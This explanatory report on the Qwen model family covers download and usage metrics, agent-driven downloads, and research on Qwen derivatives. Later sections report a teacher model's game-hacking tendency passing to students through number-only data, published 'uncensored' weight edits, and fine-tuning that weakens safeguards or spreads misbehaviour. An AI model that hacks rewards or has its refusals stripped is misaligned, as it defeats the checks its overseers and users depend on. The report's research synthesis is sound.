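Qwen3.8-27B was among the five most-liked models on the Hub within 48 hours of its release, EconoTimes reported. It reached first place in September, passing DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3, Llama 3 and the image generator FLUX.1. It received nearly 19,000 likes in under three months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). More than two-thirds of those came in the first month, so interest was already fading.

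Qwen3.8-27B's 19,000 likes are some of the best evidence that Qwen's popularity doesn't come only from software loading small models by default. The model is too large for most automated tests, and people had to visit its page to like it. But that is only about one like for every 700 registered users, and people who like models are probably more interested in new ones than the average developer. 凤凰网 also reports that Qwen shares the list of most popular open models with Kimi and DeepSeek, so it is much less dominant in likes than in downloads.

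### Coding agents on the Hub

Coding agents, which write and run software on a person's instructions, now contact the Hub directly. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 67.8% of this agent traffic in April 2026, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July, according to The AI Wire's description of Hugging Face's data. Nearly a quarter of July's agent traffic came from software not yet named in the dataset.

These shares cover only agent traffic, so they can't be used to work out how many of Qwen's downloads came from agents. Agents' share of new repositories can't be used either, because it measures uploads. The swings in Claude Code's share also suggest that a few heavy users, or changes in how Hugging Face labels the traffic, can greatly affect these shares.

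Agent traffic is probably higher than any such dataset records. If an agent writes a program that loads a model through Transformers, the request may look the same as one from a program a person wrote.

Download counts are weaker evidence of human choice when agents download the models than when ordinary automation does. With an ordinary test pipeline, a programmer chose the model that the pipeline keeps downloading. But if a programmer asks an agent to add a feature that sorts customer emails, the agent might pick Qwen3-0.6B, run thirty tests on fresh machines that each download the model, and report that the feature works. The count goes up by at least thirty, and the programmer may not know which model the product contains.

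If agents tend to pick the models that appear most often in their training data, this would help families that are already popular, including Qwen and perhaps older Llama models, which appear in years of tutorials. These downloads would still reflect real use if the product reached customers, but they would be weaker evidence that people had compared the options and preferred Qwen.

OpenRouter's token counts have a similar weakness, since agents account for most of the tokens. But a developer usually chooses the agent's model and pays for its use, so they have more reason to care about the choice.

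### Where Qwen's lead shrinks

The size of Qwen's lead, and whether it has one, depends on the measure:

| Measure | Period | Qwen compared with Google | Qwen compared with Meta | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads from the Hub | January to July 2026 | 4.9 times as many | 9 times as many | Qwen |
| GGUF downloads | Monthly, 2026 | Nearly twice Gemma's | Over 5 times Llama's | Qwen |
| Requests on OpenRouter | Week of 2 November 2026 | 0.4 times as many | More than twice as many | DeepSeek |
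| Mentions in AI papers | July to 24 August 2026 | 1.5 times Gemma's | 0.7 times Llama's | Llama |

The OpenRouter comparison with Google is unfair to Qwen as a test of open models, because Google's total includes requests to its closed Gemini models. Qwen's total also includes some closed models, but they make up a much smaller share. If only Google's open Gemma models were counted, Qwen might still be ahead.

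Qwen's advantage over Meta appears in every measure except research papers, where old models stay in use longest. Three of these measures come from different groups of people, so several unrelated errors would be needed to produce the same result.

Alibaba's lead over other Chinese developers is much less secure. DeepSeek received more than five times as many requests as Qwen on OpenRouter, with only a few models. Developers tend to choose Qwen when they want a small model to build into a product or run on a laptop, but those renting a large model for an agent mostly choose DeepSeek or another rival.

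## What experiments show about models built on Qwen

When many developers and researchers start from the same model family, its quirks can carry over into their work. Qwen was the base of 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF). Experiments have tested whether research results from Qwen hold for other models, and whether models built on Qwen keep its hidden traits, political censorship and safeguards.

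### Training with random rewards

Researchers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics. The model attempts each question several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes those with higher marks more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with deliberately bad marking. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

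| Attempts that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those with a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of them, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models in the same way. Rewarding wrong answers also helped two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. But random rewards and rewards for wrong answers almost never helped Llama models or the Allen Institute's OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

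Random marks can improve a model because the training method, GRPO, limits how far each update can change a token's probability, for instance to a fifth up or down. GRPO makes a token more likely if it appears in an attempt that scored above average, and less likely if the attempt scored below. Without the limit, random marks should make these changes cancel out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 85%. Its upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, so GRPO blocks some decreases but no increases. For a token at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and the changes roughly cancel. The model therefore drifts towards whatever it already does most often.

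Qwen2.5-Math already often reasoned by writing Python code, although it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. Training with bad rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

More frequent use of code can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have added only 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards.

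### Test questions in the training data

Wu and colleagues, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, suspected that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: completed the question word for word | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gave the right answer anyway | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025: completed the question word for word | 0% | 0% |
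| LiveMathBench, May 2025: gave the right answer anyway | 2.0% | 1.0% |

A model that can complete half of the MATH-500 questions exactly was very likely trained on them. Qwen's advantage disappeared on LiveMathBench, a newer test.

Next, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverting the correct rewards quickly ruined its performance. The researchers concluded that leaked questions were the main reason random rewards had seemed to work.

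The leak is well established, but its role in the random-reward gains is less certain. Besides being new, the arithmetic problems differed from MATH-500 in requiring long calculations with decimal answers, where writing code without running it is little help. The correct reward also used a sliding scale instead of marking answers right or wrong. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. It argues that its own training questions don't overlap with Qwen's, though it acknowledges that Qwen2.5-Math may have had some exposure to the MATH test.

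Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in a critique of several such studies, argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the untrained model with a better prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better before training when prompted without its official chat format. Much of the apparent improvement in mathematics came from the model learning to answer in the expected format.

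In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". One of their original results supports this. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Why a result on Qwen may not generalise

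Rewarding answers at random during training can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 20 points. If a new method that rewards confident answers, without using an answer key, produces the same gain, the result is no evidence that rewarding confidence helps. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods that also train without an answer key and found that both worked on Qwen but often did nothing for other model families.

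*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a similar difference. When researchers reversed the marks on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean marks. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. Someone who tested only Qwen could easily conclude that incorrect marks hardly matter.

Researchers can address this problem with fairly little extra work by adding a run with random rewards, repeating the experiment on a second model family, and using test questions newer than the model. These checks matter more as Qwen appears in a growing share of AI papers.

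Qwen2.5 had memorised far more test questions than Llama 3.1, and Wu and colleagues found similar memorisation in Qwen3, though any model trained on large amounts of web text can memorise test questions. Random-reward training can affect other model families too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a maths problem sharply changed the outcome, although the rewards were random in both cases. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

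These laboratory results are a good reason to doubt some published research on Qwen, but they don't show that products built on Qwen work badly.

### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could pass a trait to another through data that had nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, mostly with Qwen2.5-7B and a Gemma 3 model:

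1. They told one copy of the model, the teacher, that it loved wolves, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student, a Qwen model, named wolves 8.9% of the time before this training and up to 50.4% afterwards, although the training data never mentioned an animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that such experiments can't show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only a tendency to mention wolves.

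The effect mostly depends on the teacher and student having the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, which Alibaba and the Allen Institute trained separately. The table gives how often each student named the animal:

| Animal | Qwen before | Qwen after OLMo's numbers | OLMo before | OLMo after Qwen's numbers |
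|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

The largest increase was 1.3 points, and four of the six rates fell.

Subliminal learning doesn't strictly require a shared base model, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with much smaller models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students named the animal more readily than any student in the control group, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

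Two developers who both use Qwen are therefore more likely to share a base model, the main condition for subliminal learning, than two who choose model families at random. But Qwen includes many base models, so the roughly 150,000 derivatives on the Hub fall into many smaller groups. A fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B and a fine-tune of Qwen3-0.6B, for example, share a brand name and probably some training data, but not a base model.

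The effect is also fragile in Qwen. Alibaba's default system prompt, the hidden text at the start of a conversation, identifies the model as Qwen. When Nief and colleagues removed this text before asking about animals, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. They found transfer only when they trained the student through LoRA, a common kind of adapter, and not when they retrained all its parameters. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer with full retraining in a small Pythia model. Even if transfer happened only with adapters, the many developers who use them would not be protected.

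Traits more serious than a love of wolves can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that tended to hack in a game generated only numbers, and students trained on those numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of episodes.

Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning more reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models than in Qwen. Others have found it in Gemma 3, OLMo and Pythia, though Nief and colleagues didn't see it in Llama 3.1. These are also laboratory results, and none of the studies traced a trait from one publicly released Qwen derivative to another.

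### Political censorship in Japanese derivatives

Chinese law requires AI services offered to the public to uphold "socialist core values", and Chinese models often refuse political questions. A 2026 study in the journal PNAS Nexus tested nine models on 145 such questions. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the Chinese models refused 30–60% of the time, compared with 0–3% for the Western models.

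The best evidence on published models built on Qwen comes from *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025), which tested four such models from three Japanese companies. Ito and Takaguchi asked the models 300 questions in Chinese from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University designed to check compliance, then searched the answers for phrases that signal a refusal or a reservation.

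| Models | Answers with a refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Nine Qwen models among them | 29.7–67.0% |
| Japanese derivatives A and B | 0% |
| Japanese derivative C | 11.0% |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7% |
| Four Llama models, average | 5.8% |

Censorship evidently survived in some derivatives but not in others. Derivative C answered a question about Taiwan by citing the Chinese constitution and calling the island an inseparable part of China. Derivatives A and B seemed largely free of such censorship when the researchers read their answers. The three companies had trained all four models further on Japanese text, so this training alone doesn't explain the difference.

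The percentages are only a rough measure of censorship. Some of the questions ask how to spread false information, for example, which a model might refuse for ordinary safety reasons. One Llama 2 model refused or hedged on 21.3% of them. The study also didn't test questions in Japanese, the language Japanese customers would mostly use. Still, some derivatives of Chinese models appear as "domestic base models" in projects backed by the Japanese government, and a ministry might want to know about these results before choosing one.

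An earlier informal test also suggested that fine-tuning could remove the censorship. Willison (2024) cited a developer who found little or none of it in the Dolphin fine-tunes of Qwen2.

### Refusals and opinions

A model that no longer refuses questions may still take Beijing's side. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with an "uncensored" copy that a member of the public had made by editing a small part of its weights. Ko has a stake in the subject as a member of Taiwan's parliament, but the study is carefully designed, with an American model (Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt) and control questions about other countries.

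The original Qwen model refused to answer 23 of 27 times when Ko asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The uncensored copy never refused. But it still usually agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China:

| Probability of agreeing | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen, uncensored copy | 77% | 98% | 80% |
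| Nvidia's model, original | 6% | 91% | 3% |

People use traditional characters in Taiwan and simplified ones in mainland China. Nvidia's model almost reversed its answer when Ko changed only the characters. In 740,000 web documents, Ko found that text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often when it was written in simplified characters as when it was written in traditional ones, so any model trained on Chinese web text could pick up the difference. Nvidia also used some training data generated by Chinese companies' models, which may have contributed.

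Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, so this lean appears in both American and Chinese models. Frequent refusals are more typical of Chinese models, and Qwen's extend to English more than some others' do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, whereas Qwen3.8-Flash-Next refused all nine times when Ko asked it about 1989 in English.

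Developers can change these defaults if they know about them. Ko told the uncensored copy, in four sentences added to its instructions, that Taiwan is a sovereign state and not under Beijing's jurisdiction. The copy's answers then matched that position almost perfectly in all three scripts. This was an easy test because the instructions contained the answers. A developer who uses Qwen to sort invoices has no reason to write such instructions and probably doesn't need them.

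Models trained on another model's answers are harder to judge. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which censorship passed from DeepSeek-R1 to models trained on its output. Some of those models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, are built on Qwen, so their censorship could have come from either Qwen or DeepSeek-R1. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a newer experiment in which the company CTGT trained a model on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers. The findings undercut the fear that such training transfers Chinese political ideas.

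### Safeguards in Qwen and its derivatives

Official safety tests of Qwen are scarce. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, tested 15 Chinese models in July 2025, nine of them Qwen. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, one model was in the safest category, three were low risk and nine were medium risk. CAICT kept most individual results anonymous, but because only four models were rated better than medium risk, at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been medium risk or worse.

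US government tests suggest that Alibaba isn't the only Chinese developer whose models have patchy safeguards. NIST, the US standards agency, reported security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models, and CAISI (2026) described the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as mixed.

Qwen's smallest models resist attacks much less well than its largest. F5 (2026), which sells security products, tested eight Qwen3.5 models for resistance to attacks. The two smallest, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, scored below 2, while the largest scored 92.37. Small models account for most of Qwen's downloads, so the most downloaded versions are probably among the easiest to manipulate. Small models are also less able to help with anything dangerous, so the greater risk may be that a hostile message from outside misleads a product built on one.

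Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards further, even by accident. Qi and colleagues reported in a 2024 conference paper, cited in *Position* (2026), that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". Nief and colleagues also cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, made models misbehave much more broadly. That effect appeared across several model families and sizes, so it is a risk of fine-tuning in general.

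The uncensored copy that Ko tested shows that this also happens outside laboratories. People publish such copies on the Hub and advertise that the models no longer refuse requests. The same edit works on other families, including Nvidia's, and Alibaba can't undo it once someone has downloaded the weights. Accidental weakening in ordinary commercial fine-tunes is harder to measure, because the hospital in the earlier example would probably test how well its model summarises letters, but not whether it still refuses dangerous requests.
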